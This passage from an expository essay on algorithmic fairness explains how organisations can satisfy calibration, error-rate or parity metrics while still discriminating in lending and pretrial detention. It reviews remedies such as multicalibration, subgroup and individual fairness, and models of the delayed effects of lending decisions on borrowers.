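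The method doesn't depend on geography. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) observe that giving every member of a group the group's average risk score is perfectly calibrated but hurts members whose risk is below average. The method can also favour a group. If white defendants' average risk is below the detention threshold, a court could give all of them that average score and detain none, while scoring Black defendants individually.

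Corbett-Davies and Goel describe another version that starts from accurate scores. An official sorts defendants into risk categories, using a different cut-off for each race so that defendants in the same category reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. The categories are calibrated, but some defendants go to jail while equally risky defendants of another race go home.

### Using all the relevant information

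As a remedy, Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk from all the relevant information and then apply one threshold to everybody. If the estimates are accurate, nobody is refused a loan while a riskier person gets one. In the example, 48 more minority applicants and 12 more majority applicants would receive loans.

Relevant information can include protected traits. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court that used the same cut-off for both would hold women to a stricter standard. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. In an expanded 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues add a medical case. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. If doctors used a model that ignored race and screened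 everyone with an estimated risk above 1.5%, they would in effect screen white patients whose actual risk was above about 1%, but Asian patients only if their actual risk was above about 3%.

This remedy has drawbacks. The law sometimes forbids using protected traits, and race-specific medical tools might encourage false beliefs about inherent differences. Collecting more data also costs money, though Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a few facts often provide most of the predictive power.

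A dishonest bank could still choose which information to collect. If it never asked about income, it could truthfully say it had used all the information it had. It could also choose a convenient target variable. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider errors in the recorded outcome "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead of drug arrests, since police arrest Black and Hispanic people for drug crimes more often than white people who commit the same offences.

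### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, a stricter form of calibration that would expose the redlining bank. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap and need not be related to race or sex. Among the members of any group who have a given score, the average true risk must be within a small tolerance, α, of that score.

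Suppose the 60 low-risk applicants in District 2 are the ones with steady incomes, and the collection includes "people in District 2 with steady incomes". The bank scores them at 30% but their true risk is 10%, so it fails the definition. To meet it, the bank would have to lower their score to 10% and raise the score of the other 40 to 60%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that repeats such corrections until no group in the collection has an error above the tolerance. An organisation can apply the method to any existing model. The corrected scores will be at least as accurate as the originals, which is not guaranteed when an organisation equalises error rates.

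The main practical burden is the amount of data required. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a large collection of groups is feasible. Increasing precision takes more data than adding groups. In the simplest version of the analysis, halving α multiplies the required sample by 64, although the paper later improves this bound.

A bank can still cheat in several ways. Each group in the collection must make up a minimum share of the population, so very small groups get no protection. If the bank leaves income out of its data, no auditor can form the group of people with steady incomes. The method also requires data on how people's loans turned out. A bank that lends to nobody in District 2 has no repayment records from there, so an auditor would need trial loans or another lender's data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explicitly set aside bias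 in the data itself. Multicalibration also applies only to scores, so a bank with flawless scores could still set a lower maximum risk for minority applicants than for everyone else.

### Lowering a false positive rate without helping anyone

ProPublica relied on error rates in the COMPAS dispute, but an organisation can manipulate these as well. Suppose that 1,000 defendants in one group would not have reoffended, and a court detains 200 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. Police then start arresting members of this group for minor drug offences. The court releases 1,000 of these new defendants before trial, and none reoffends. The false positive rate is now 200 out of 2,000, or 10%.

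The false positive rate improved because the police treated the group worse. The same 200 people are still in jail, and another 1,000 have an arrest on their records. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a case like this to show that the rate is a poor guide to a group's well-being.

Other rates have the same weakness when an organisation can influence who is in the pool. An employer that hires 10 of 100 female applicants and 20 of 100 male applicants has an impact ratio of 0.5. If it discouraged 50 of the unsuccessful women from applying, the ratio would rise to 1 even though it hired no more women.

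The easiest safeguard is to publish the counts behind each rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel want debates about fairness to start from real-world quantities, such as the size of the jail population, which would not have changed in this example. A rule based on individual risk also removes the benefit of the manipulation, because arresting more low-risk people does not justify detaining the original 200. Neither safeguard determines who should be in the pool.

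### Lowering it by predicting badly

A court can also reduce its false positive rate by making its predictions worse. Researchers often measure the quality of a risk score by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC for a group is the probability that a randomly chosen member who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen member who did not. Perfect scores have an AUC of 1, and scores no better than a coin flip have an AUC of 0.5.

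Corbett-Davies and Goel trained their own model on the Broward County data to predict arrests for violent crime. Its AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so it predicted about equally well for both. They set the detention threshold at a 25% risk, which amounts to accepting four detentions to prevent one violent crime. The false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Among Black defendants, 21% were arrested again for a violent offence, compared with 12% of white defendants.

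They then made the scores for Black defendants less informative. They merged some low-risk people with some high-risk people, gave everyone in the merged group its average risk, and repeated this with larger and larger groups. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance.

For example, suppose 50 defendants each have a 10% risk of reoffending and another 50 each have a 30% risk. The court detains the second 50, of whom 35 would not have reoffended. Since 80 of the 100 defendants would not have reoffended, the false positive rate is 35 out of 80, or 44%. Now the court merges 40 people from each half and gives all 80 a score of 20%, which puts them below the threshold for detention, so they go free. Only 10 people remain in jail, 7 of whom would not have reoffended, and the rate drops to 9%. But 40 other people with the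 same risk as those 10 are free because the court ignored what it knew about them. The people still detained in Corbett-Davies and Goel's experiment were likewise "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest defendants.

Merging lowers the rate only when the group's average risk is below the threshold. With a threshold of 15%, merging would have sent more people to jail. Redlining by district is the same operation, in which the bank refused loans because the district's average did not meet its cut-off.

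The experiment is also relevant to a common argument for equal error rates. Hardt and colleagues suggested that requiring them would push companies to collect better information about the group that suffers more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that when groups have different base rates, their false positive rates will usually differ even with excellent information, and that throwing information away can close the gap.

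Their reply works best against rules that equalise only the false positive rate. In the small example, merging also reduces the true positive rate from 75% to 15%, so a court that had to satisfy equalized odds would find this trick harder to use. Publishing the AUC for each group would also expose it.

### Discrimination hidden inside group averages

Someone could detect all the tricks so far by comparing the treatment of individuals with the same risk. Group averages can also hide differences between groups that nobody thought to compare. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population divided equally by race and sex, and a system that selects only Black men and white women.

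| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White people | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Demographic parity holds for race and for sex, but no Black woman or white man is selected. If half the people in each of the four combinations of race and sex are qualified, equal opportunity also holds for race and for sex. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party.

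Unfair treatment can satisfy a fairness definition even when no one intends to deceive. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for removing bias often equalised treatment between groups defined by a single trait but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of traits.

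An auditor can't demand equality for every conceivable group, since any imperfect system is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule about protected traits can define, such as "Black, female and disabled". Their definition, subgroup fairness, requires that for every such group

share of the population in the group × gap between its selection rate and the overall rate ≤ γ,

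where γ is a small tolerance. Each cell in the table holds 25% of the population and has a gap of 50 percentage points, so the product is 0.125, and the system fails if γ is 0.01. Another version of the definition compares false positive rates.

The data requirement is manageable because the sample needed to estimate every group's selection rate grows with the number of traits, not the number of groups. With 18 yes-or-no traits, for example, an auditor can form 2¹⁸, or 262,144, groups by requiring any chosen set of those traits.

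Finding the mistreated group is harder. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts something a little better than chance when perhaps no rule predicts it well. If a system treats a group differently, knowing who belongs to that group helps to predict the system's decisions. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions from people's protected traits identifies a group that the system treats differently. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve this problem quickly in every case, even for simple combinations of traits. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration is equally hard.

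Real data are often easier than the worst case. Kearns and colleagues treated training as a game in which a Learner proposes a decision rule, an Auditor looks for the group with the worst violation, and the Learner adjusts the rule. They used ordinary regression to find that group and tested the method on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. The resulting rules had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of groups and still made useful predictions.

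An auditor who finds a mistreated group has proved that the system violates the definition, but one who finds none may have missed one because the search is difficult. The definition also permits large gaps for small groups. If γ is 0.01, a group that makes up 5% of the population can have a gap of 20 points, and a group that makes up 1% can have any gap. Kearns and colleagues accept this because small groups provide too few cases for a reliable estimate, but in a city of a million people, 1% is 10,000 residents.

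### Choosing the wrong people at the right rate

An organisation that selects people at equal rates from every group, and even from every subgroup, can still choose which members to select. Dwork and colleagues give several examples of how it could abuse that freedom. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, half of whom would repay. A hostile bank could approve the 50 who would repay in one group and the 50 who would default in the other. This satisfies demographic parity, but within a few years the bank's records would seem to justify refusing the second group altogether.

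Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They write that a milder form apparently occurs at firms whose auditors check how many minority candidates get interviews. The firms invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. The source is a private communication from Tal Zarsky, an anecdote that doesn't show how common the practice is.

An employer can also select the wrong people out of ignorance. In another of their examples, the most talented members of one group go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An employer that recruits equal shares of both groups from finance will get the weaker members of the first group. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, which many people would recommend as fair.

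Their advertising example combines the choice of people with the subgroup problem. A company shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups. It picks people from the first group who are likely to want the product and people from the second who are unlikely to want it. Exposure is equal, but nearly everyone who responds will come from the first group.

As a remedy, "Fairness Through Awareness" proposes individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar treatment. If the similarity measure counts repayers from both groups as alike, a bank that approves nearly all the repayers in one group must do the same in the other. The definition also rules out reverse tokenism, in which a bank rejects one outstanding majority applicant so that it can point to that person whenever a minority applicant complains. Individual fairness applies to every pair of people, so it does not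 exempt small groups.

The computation is manageable, because a standard method called linear programming finds the best decision rule that meets the condition. Defining the measure of similarity takes more work, because a thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs and somebody has to justify the distance between the members of each. Dwork and colleagues consider asking a panel of experts about some of the pairs and estimating the rest, but leave open how many questions that would take.

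They also show how a hostile company could get around individual fairness. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 belong to a protected group. A similarity measure based on credit scores sorts everyone into two clusters that are far apart. The low-credit cluster contains 90 members of the protected group and 90 of the 900 other people. The company sends everyone in that cluster an offensive advertisement designed to drive them away. It has treated similar people alike, but it has driven away 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else.

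Demographic parity would prevent this, so Dwork and colleagues propose combining the two ideas by requiring parity between groups and similar treatment within each group, while relaxing the similar-treatment requirement for people from different groups. If the hostile bank had to treat the defaulters in one group much like the repayers in that group, it could not approve only the defaulters. However, repayers in different groups would no longer have a strict guarantee of similar treatment.

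### What passing or failing a test is worth

These constructions prove that passing a fairness test does not establish that a system is fair. Whether a test is useful as a warning sign is a separate question, which depends on how much more often unfair systems fail it than fair ones do. No single example can answer that. In fact, a second number would expose each of the main examples:

| Unfair practice | What it satisfies | What would expose it |
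|---|---|---|
| Scoring by district | Calibration and predictive parity | True positive rates of 84% and 24% |
| Arresting more low-risk people | Equal false positive rates | Counts of arrests and detentions |
| Making scores worse for one group | Equal false positive rates | AUC of 0.57 against 0.75 |
| Selecting Black men and white women | Demographic parity for race and for sex | Selection rates for the four combined groups |
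| Approving defaulters in one group | Demographic parity | True positive rates of 100% and 0% |

When base rates differ, even an honest organisation can't meet a requirement that every metric be equal. If the bank in the first example scored individuals accurately, its true positive rates would still be 96% and 83%.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use weather forecasts to illustrate the problem. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were accurate. But the first city's mayor could complain that its dry days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's dry days. The error rates differ because one city is wetter. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same effect in real medical data. Screening everyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes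 would give false positive rates of 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans, though the rule applies the same standard to both.

On these grounds Corbett-Davies and Goel call the popular definitions "poor measures for detecting discriminatory algorithms". Their argument shows that a gap in error rates can come from unequal treatment or from a difference in risk, and that one can't tell which from the rates alone. A gap therefore doesn't prove discrimination, but it can still be worth investigating. The redlining bank has a 60-point gap in true positive rates, while the honest bank has a 14-point gap. An auditor who saw the larger gap could ask the bank to score its applicants again using their individual records, and would then find the 48 missing minority borrowers.

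A metric is likely to become less informative once an organisation has to satisfy it. A court that doesn't have to equalise false positive rates has little reason to make its own predictions worse, so if its rates are equal, it probably didn't make them equal that way. In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill, which never passed, that sought to require pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. Making bad predictions would have been one way to comply with such a law.

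Mathematics can't establish how many organisations would cheat like this. Redlining and bad predictions both have drawbacks for an organisation, while choosing a flattering metric to report is easier than changing any decisions. A court or lender may be more likely to respond to a legal requirement honestly, by setting a different threshold for each group, but even that can harm the people the law is meant to protect.

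## Models of what happens after the decision

Giving each group its own cut-off changes who goes to jail or gets a loan. Researchers have calculated how these changes would affect people, both immediately and over the following years.

### People near the cut-off

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue for a single cut-off by weighing the harm of detention against the benefit of preventing crime. Suppose society would accept four detentions to prevent one violent crime. Detaining 100 people who each have a 30% risk prevents 30 crimes, which is worth 120 detentions, so the benefit exceeds the harm. Detaining 100 people who each have a 20% risk prevents 20 crimes, which is worth only 80. The harm and benefit are equal at a 25% risk, which is the harm of one detention divided by the benefit of preventing one crime. If that harm and benefit are the same for everyone, 25% is the best cut-off for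 every group.

A court that follows this rule will usually still have unequal error rates across groups. In the earlier example of degraded scores, half the defendants had a 10% risk and half a 30% risk, and detaining the riskier half gave a false positive rate of 44%. In a group where 80% have a 10% risk and 20% have a 30% risk, detaining the higher-risk defendants gives a rate of 16%, although the court treats people with the same risk identically.

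Whether a court holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people whose risk is close to the cut-off. A false positive rate averages over everybody, so it depends heavily on how many people are far from the cut-off. A gap in false positive rates therefore doesn't prove discrimination. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The share of detained people who reoffend is ambiguous too, since a low share may come from a low cut-off or a low base rate. The same ambiguity has long affected studies of discrimination by human decision-makers.

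### Equal false positive rates in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculated what equal false positive rates would require in Broward County, assuming that 25% was the right cut-off for detention. The method with the smallest loss would use cut-offs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 paper swaps these numbers, evidently by mistake. A 17% cut-off for Black defendants would widen the gap in false positive rates, and the same paragraph describes the white cut-off as too strict and the Black one as too lenient.) Demographic parity would require almost the same cut-offs, 31% and 16%.

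White defendants with risks between 17% and 25% would go to jail even though, by assumption, detaining them does more harm than good. For every 100 people detained at 20% risk, the net harm equals that of 20 detentions. Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31% would go free, which is good for them, but 100 people at 28% risk would commit 28 violent crimes. Preventing those crimes would be as valuable as avoiding 112 detentions, and would require only 100. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect the extra crimes to fall mainly on the defendants' own communities. On these assumptions, both groups are worse off than under a single cut-off of 25%.

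Each assumption is open to challenge. Jail may do more damage in Black communities, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that this could justify a higher cut-off for Black defendants. Stevenson and Mayson's survey suggests that the right cut-off for everyone is far above 31%. If so, raising the cut-off for Black defendants from 25% to 31% would be an improvement, and only the change for white defendants would do harm. Arrest data may also overstate Black defendants' risk. If they do so by about a quarter, a recorded risk of 31% corresponds to a true risk of 25%, and the higher cut-off corrects the error. The calculation shows that equalising error rates makes decisions worse when a court already has accurate estimates and the right cut-off, but few real courts can be confident of either.

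### Levelling down

Jailing the white defendants between 17% and 25% is levelling down, because it narrows the gap in false positive rates without freeing any Black defendants.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares two measures of unfairness. The egalitarian measure is the difference between the groups' losses, and the Rawlsian measure is the loss of the worse-off group. Suppose a bank refuses 20% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The egalitarian measure is 30 percentage points, and the bank can bring it to zero by refusing 50% of white applicants too. The Rawlsian measure stays at 50%, so a bank trying to reduce it has no incentive to refuse more white applicants.

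Valdrighi and colleagues tested both measures in a simulation based on American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850. As the bank gave more weight to the egalitarian measure, it raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700. That cut-off hardly changed with the Rawlsian measure. The bank lowered the cut-off for Black applicants under both measures.

The levelling-down objection applies only when refusing someone in the better-off group frees nothing for anyone else. If a fund can pay for only ten scholarships, refusing one applicant lets another receive the money, so the objection does not apply.

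A survey offers some evidence on whether people consider equal results fair when groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about software that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three combined systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one with 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

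When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal treatment. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. It clearly beat the compromise at the average and usually beat the system that raised both races to the higher level, though less decisively. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original accuracies as a reference point. Dislike of levelling down can't explain why participants preferred keeping the difference to raising both races to the higher level, because raising Race B to 88% makes nobody worse off. The preference also depended on the cause of the gap. If the race with the more accurate model also had more training data, participants no longer showed a significant preference among the three systems.

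Tong and colleagues recruited mainly through a university's computer science mailing lists, student residences and data science groups, and kept only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey. The survey showed participants accuracy figures but not base rates or cut-offs. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of whether defendants would accept unequal false positive rates.

### A model of lending

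Moving a cut-off also affects what happens to people later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled these effects for borrowers in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*.

The model follows one round of lending. Each group has a score distribution, π(x), which is the share of its members with score x. A person with that score repays with probability ρ(x). The bank earns u₊ on a repaid loan and loses an amount on a default, written as a negative number, u₋. Its expected gain from lending to someone with score x is

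u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)).

The borrower's score rises by c₊ after repayment and changes by c₋, another negative number, after a default. The expected change is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

If τ(x) is the share of people with score x who get a loan, the average change across the whole group is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x).

People who are refused keep their old scores. Liu and colleagues say a policy does "active harm" when Δμ is negative, and "relative harm" when Δμ is lower than it would be if the bank simply maximised profit.

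Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default subtracts 150. A loan then raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. In the disadvantaged group, 40% of people repay with probability 0.9, 20% with probability 0.7 and 40% with probability 0.4. Their expected score changes are +52.5, +7.5 and −60 points. The bank lends to the people with the best scores first.

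| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 40% | +21 |
| 60% | +22.5 |
| 80% | +10.5 |
| 100% | −1.5 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of these values the outcome curve. It rises while the bank adds people who are likely to benefit, peaks at 60%, and falls as the bank reaches people who will probably default. It crosses zero at 97.5%.

Now suppose the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. It makes money only on people whose chance of repayment is above 80%, so it lends to the top 40% and the group's average score rises by 21 points. The bank is more cautious than the borrowers' interests require, because it loses four times what it could gain, while they lose only twice what they could gain. Liu and colleagues prove that maximising profit never does active harm when the bank is more cautious in this sense. A lender that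 recovered most of its money through fees and collateral might be less cautious, and then the result would not apply.

### When parity helps and when it harms

Demographic parity can move the lending rate to either side of the peak. Let the advantaged group consist of 80% who repay with probability 0.9 and 20% who repay with probability 0.4. Left alone, the bank would lend to 80% of that group. If it has to use the same rate for both groups, the most profitable rate depends on their relative sizes:

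| Disadvantaged group's share of the population | Lending rate for both groups | Average change in the disadvantaged group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 80% | +10.5 |
| 20% to 50% | 60% | +22.5 |
| Over 50% | 40% | +21 |

Between lending rates of 60% and 80%, each additional borrower from the advantaged group earns the bank 0.5 on average, and each one from the disadvantaged group costs it 2. Expanding lending is therefore worthwhile only if the advantaged group is more than four times as large as the disadvantaged group. As a side effect of the bank's profitable lending to the advantaged group, a small minority gets many loans that its members can't repay. A medium-sized minority benefits slightly. If the disadvantaged group is the majority, it gets the same loans as before, and the bank achieves parity by halving its lending to the advantaged group.

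The harm to a small minority in this example is relative, since its average score still rises. The harm would be active if everyone in the advantaged group repaid with probability 0.9, because the bank would then lend to everybody and the minority's average score would fall by 1.5 points.

Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity avoids some of the harm done by demographic parity when the groups' scores have the same spread and differ only in their average, given a few further conditions. But in the example, it does slightly worse than demographic parity. If the disadvantaged group is a tenth of the population, equal opportunity raises its lending rate to 83.5%, and the average gain falls to 8.4 points.

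Requiring a bank to lend to the same share of future repayers in each group can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 40% of that group repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.05, while half of the advantaged group repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.7. A profit-maximising bank lends to 40% of the disadvantaged group and 50% of the advantaged group. It reaches 93% of the future repayers in the disadvantaged group but only 56% of those in the advantaged group. If the disadvantaged group is a minority, the bank loses the least profit by equalising those rates through a cut in that group's lending rate from 40% to 24%. Liu and colleagues attribute this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group.

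They also ran the model on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt had used to test equal opportunity, with the same assumed changes of +75 and −150 points. Whether demographic parity harmed Black borrowers depended on how much a default cost the bank relative to the profit on a repaid loan. When a default cost four times the profit, demographic parity lowered their average score, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the policies lowered it, because the bank was so cautious that even demographic parity didn't lead it to lend too much.

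The test used real scores and repayment rates, but no observations of how people's scores later changed. The model also assumes that a refusal does not lower a person's credit score. Liu and colleagues note that it can, though by much less than a default, and show how to add this effect to the model.

The case for fairness definitions is stronger when a bank underestimates how likely a disadvantaged group is to repay. Suppose the bank underestimates, and so refuses, half of the group's members who repay with probability 0.9. It then lends to only 20% of the group, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points instead of 21. The range of lending rates that would raise the score at least as much as maximising profit widens from between 40% and 62.5% to between 20% and 80%. A definition that pushes the bank to lend more partly corrects its mistake. If the bank overestimated the group, the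 same push would make the outcome worse.

### Populations that respond

A model of one round of lending leaves out much of what happens over time. Police who patrol a neighbourhood more heavily will record more crime there, and their software may then send still more patrols. Such feedback can also make the effects of a temporary intervention last. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Hu and Chen in which demographic parity in a temporary labour market leads to lasting equality in the permanent one.

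Researchers call the general problem performative prediction, because using a prediction changes the population it describes. Anyone comparing two policies must therefore test each on the population it would produce, rather than testing both on the same old records. A policy can be the best response to the situation it has created and still be a poor choice overall. For example, a bank might refuse loans to everyone in a district. The residents then never build up credit records and continue to look risky, so the refusals seem justified each year. If the bank had lent to them from the start, it might now have a profitable business there.

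Simulations let researchers try out policies that would be unethical to test on real borrowers. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built an artificial society of 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on a standard dataset of incomes in which men start out wealthier. Repaid loans make people richer. People apply more often when their group is wealthier or has received more loans recently. A lending program learns from experience to maximise profit, with or without a penalty for unfairness. These are the average results of ten runs for a program that takes account of people's reactions:

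| Penalty | Final wealth gap | Profit, in millions | Men's gain in wealth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,181 | 7.50 | 4.7 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 1,087 | 7.44 | 4.0 |
| Gap in wealth | 46.5 | 4.91 | 1.05 |

The program satisfied equal opportunity early on, so the penalty faded and the program went back to optimizing for profit. Creditworthy men and women who applied had similar chances of approval. But men applied about four times as often and received about four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in any one period fell to 1.8%. A true positive rate computed from applicants leaves out people who have stopped applying.

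Palit and colleagues describe this as the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues had predicted, but the mechanism is different. In Liu's model, parity can hurt people because they receive loans and then default on them. That harm cannot occur in Eutopia, where a default leaves the borrower no poorer. The equal-opportunity penalty produced a slightly smaller wealth gap than profit maximisation did, so it was ineffective but not damaging. According to Palit and colleagues, D'Amour and others ran an earlier simulation in 2020 in which equal opportunity caused long-term harm and profit maximisation did not. The two simulations had different results for profit maximisation, presumably because they make different assumptions about how people behave.

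The wealth penalty's success is unsurprising, because the program was trained to reduce the same wealth gap that the researchers measured. The result does show that the goal was achievable in this society, and that achieving it cost about a third of the profit.

### A fairer policy that pays for itself

Most work on fairness assumes that it leaves the organisation worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that a policy that appears to hurt the lender on existing data can turn out better for both the lender and applicants once the population has responded. Their reasoning depends on the people just below the lender's cut-off.

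In their main simulation, the lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with a five-in-six chance of repaying. If such an applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan should be profitable, while after a default the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. The lender therefore gains from lending a little more generously than would maximize current profit, as long as repayment raises scores at all.

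The theorem for Rawlsian fairness applies when disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point would, on average, be less costly to the lender after being accepted than after being refused. Giving fairness no or very little weight is then a mistake, because some fairer policy will do at least as well for both sides after deployment and strictly better for one. When scores fell by 150 points after a default and rose by 75 after repayment, the lender could profitably lower its cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 without changing the cut-off for white applicants. Larger score increases after repayment justified an even lower cut-off.

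Egalitarian fairness gave a worse result in the same simulation. It led the lender to approve more Black applicants, but also to refuse white applicants who would have been profitable. Because white applicants were the majority, the losses from refusing them outweighed the gains from the additional loans. The lender did best by ignoring egalitarian fairness.

"Better for both sides" has a narrow meaning here, because the comparison measures applicants' outcomes by a rejection rate, not by their financial health. After a default, the lender can stop dealing with the borrower, but the borrower keeps the damaged credit record. If refusals do no harm, a loan improves the average borrower's score only when the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Loans to people whose chances lie between two thirds and five sixths can then benefit both the borrower and the lender's future business. Valdrighi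 and colleagues assumed in their main simulations that every refusal lowers a score by 50 points, which reduces the borrower's threshold from 67% to 44% and makes generous lending look much safer.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found a case in which an apparent improvement was bad for borrowers. They assumed that repayment never raises a score and default lowers it by 150 points, and they judged the lender by how accurate its decisions were. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, it approved more Black applicants, many of whom defaulted and became less likely to repay in future. The lender's accuracy rose because it could then correctly refuse those people. When the researchers judged the lender by profit instead, the apparent improvement disappeared.

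### Why a metric can't show whether people benefit

Lending to everyone satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. In the example, this lowers the disadvantaged group's average score by 1.5 points if a default reduces a borrower's score by 150 points, but raises the average by 24 points if a default reduces it by only 75. Every group metric is the same in both cases, so the metrics cannot show whether the group gains or loses without a model or measurement of how loans affect people.

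That supports the complaint about downstream effects, but not the stronger claim that no metric could include them. Liu's Δμ is a number that an auditor could compare between groups. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, propose that anyone who introduces a fairness measure should state the ethical goal, the metric, and the expected long-term effects together. They apply this to European quotas for women on company boards. A quota's supporters might hope that female directors will make it easier for other women to be promoted, and researchers could later check whether that had happened.

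### Optimising outcomes directly

Someone who cares mainly about consequences might drop the usual definitions and choose the policy with the best predicted results. Liu and colleagues describe how a bank could do this by maximising the average improvement in the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, the bank would lend to 60% of the group, which would raise the average improvement from 21 points to 22.5 but halve the bank's profit from the group. Many banks would ask whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

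Lending to the middle 20%, who repay with probability 0.7, raises their average credit score only if a default lowers a borrower's score by less than 175 points. The model assumed a drop of 150, so a modest underestimate would reverse the recommendation to lend to them. Even if the average rises, three in ten of these borrowers would still default, with serious losses. A credit score is also only a proxy for financial health, so choosing what to optimise raises the same problems as choosing a target variable.

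Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, try to avoid relying on an assumed model. Their method, ELF, uses records of past decisions and what happened to people afterwards, such as their savings rate two years after applying for a loan. It picks a new decision rule using one part of the data and tests it on the other part. The test gives more weight to past cases in which the old system made a decision that the new rule would make more often. For example, if the old system approved a certain kind of applicant half the time and the new rule would approve them 80% of the time, each past approval counts 1.6 times and each refusal 0.4 times.

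ELF then calculates how bad the average outcome could plausibly be, and approves the rule only if even that estimate meets the required standard. Otherwise it returns no solution. The user chooses the acceptable risk of approving a harmful rule, such as 5%. This improves on assuming that a default lowers a credit score by 150 points.

However, the guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the organisation collected the data, which Weber and colleagues acknowledge is a demanding condition when outcomes take years to appear. The old system must also have given each kind of person some chance of receiving every decision that the new rule might make. ELF also assumes that a decision has the same effect on a person whichever system makes it. This assumption may fail if a new lending policy changes who applies or makes borrowers compete for the same houses, which are the kinds of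 response studied in performative prediction.

Eutopia shows that an outcome target can go badly wrong when the learner's model of people's reactions is inaccurate. With the same penalty on the wealth gap, a program that didn't account for those reactions ended with an average gap of 745, compared with 46.5 for one that did. Under the first program, women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's, and profit fell to 0.37 million. The choice of target mattered just as much. When the second program was set to maximise the poorer group's wealth instead of closing the gap, women's wealth grew ten times as fast as men's and the gap ended at 3,082, far larger than under pure profit maximisation.

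A bank that imposes demographic parity without a model still faces this uncertainty. It assumes that more loans will help the group that now gets fewer, but nobody can check that assumption unless the bank writes it down. An explicit model at least shows which decisions depend on the uncertain numbers. In the lending example, loans to people who repay with probability 0.9 help on average unless a default lowers the borrower's score by more than 675 points, and loans to people who repay with probability 0.4 do harm on average unless a default lowers it by less than 50. Over a wide range of assumptions, the effect of a loan is in doubt only for the middle fifth of the group. The bank could make a limited number of loans to those people and follow what happens to them, much as researchers have measured the effects of some systems in schools and health care.

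## Experiments in selective reporting of fairness results

Following borrowers for years is expensive. A company that only wants to look fair can instead compute many metrics from decisions it has already made and publish the most favorable one. Researchers have tested how much this selection can change a reported result, and how much results change when nobody is trying to mislead.

### From p-hacking to fairness hacking

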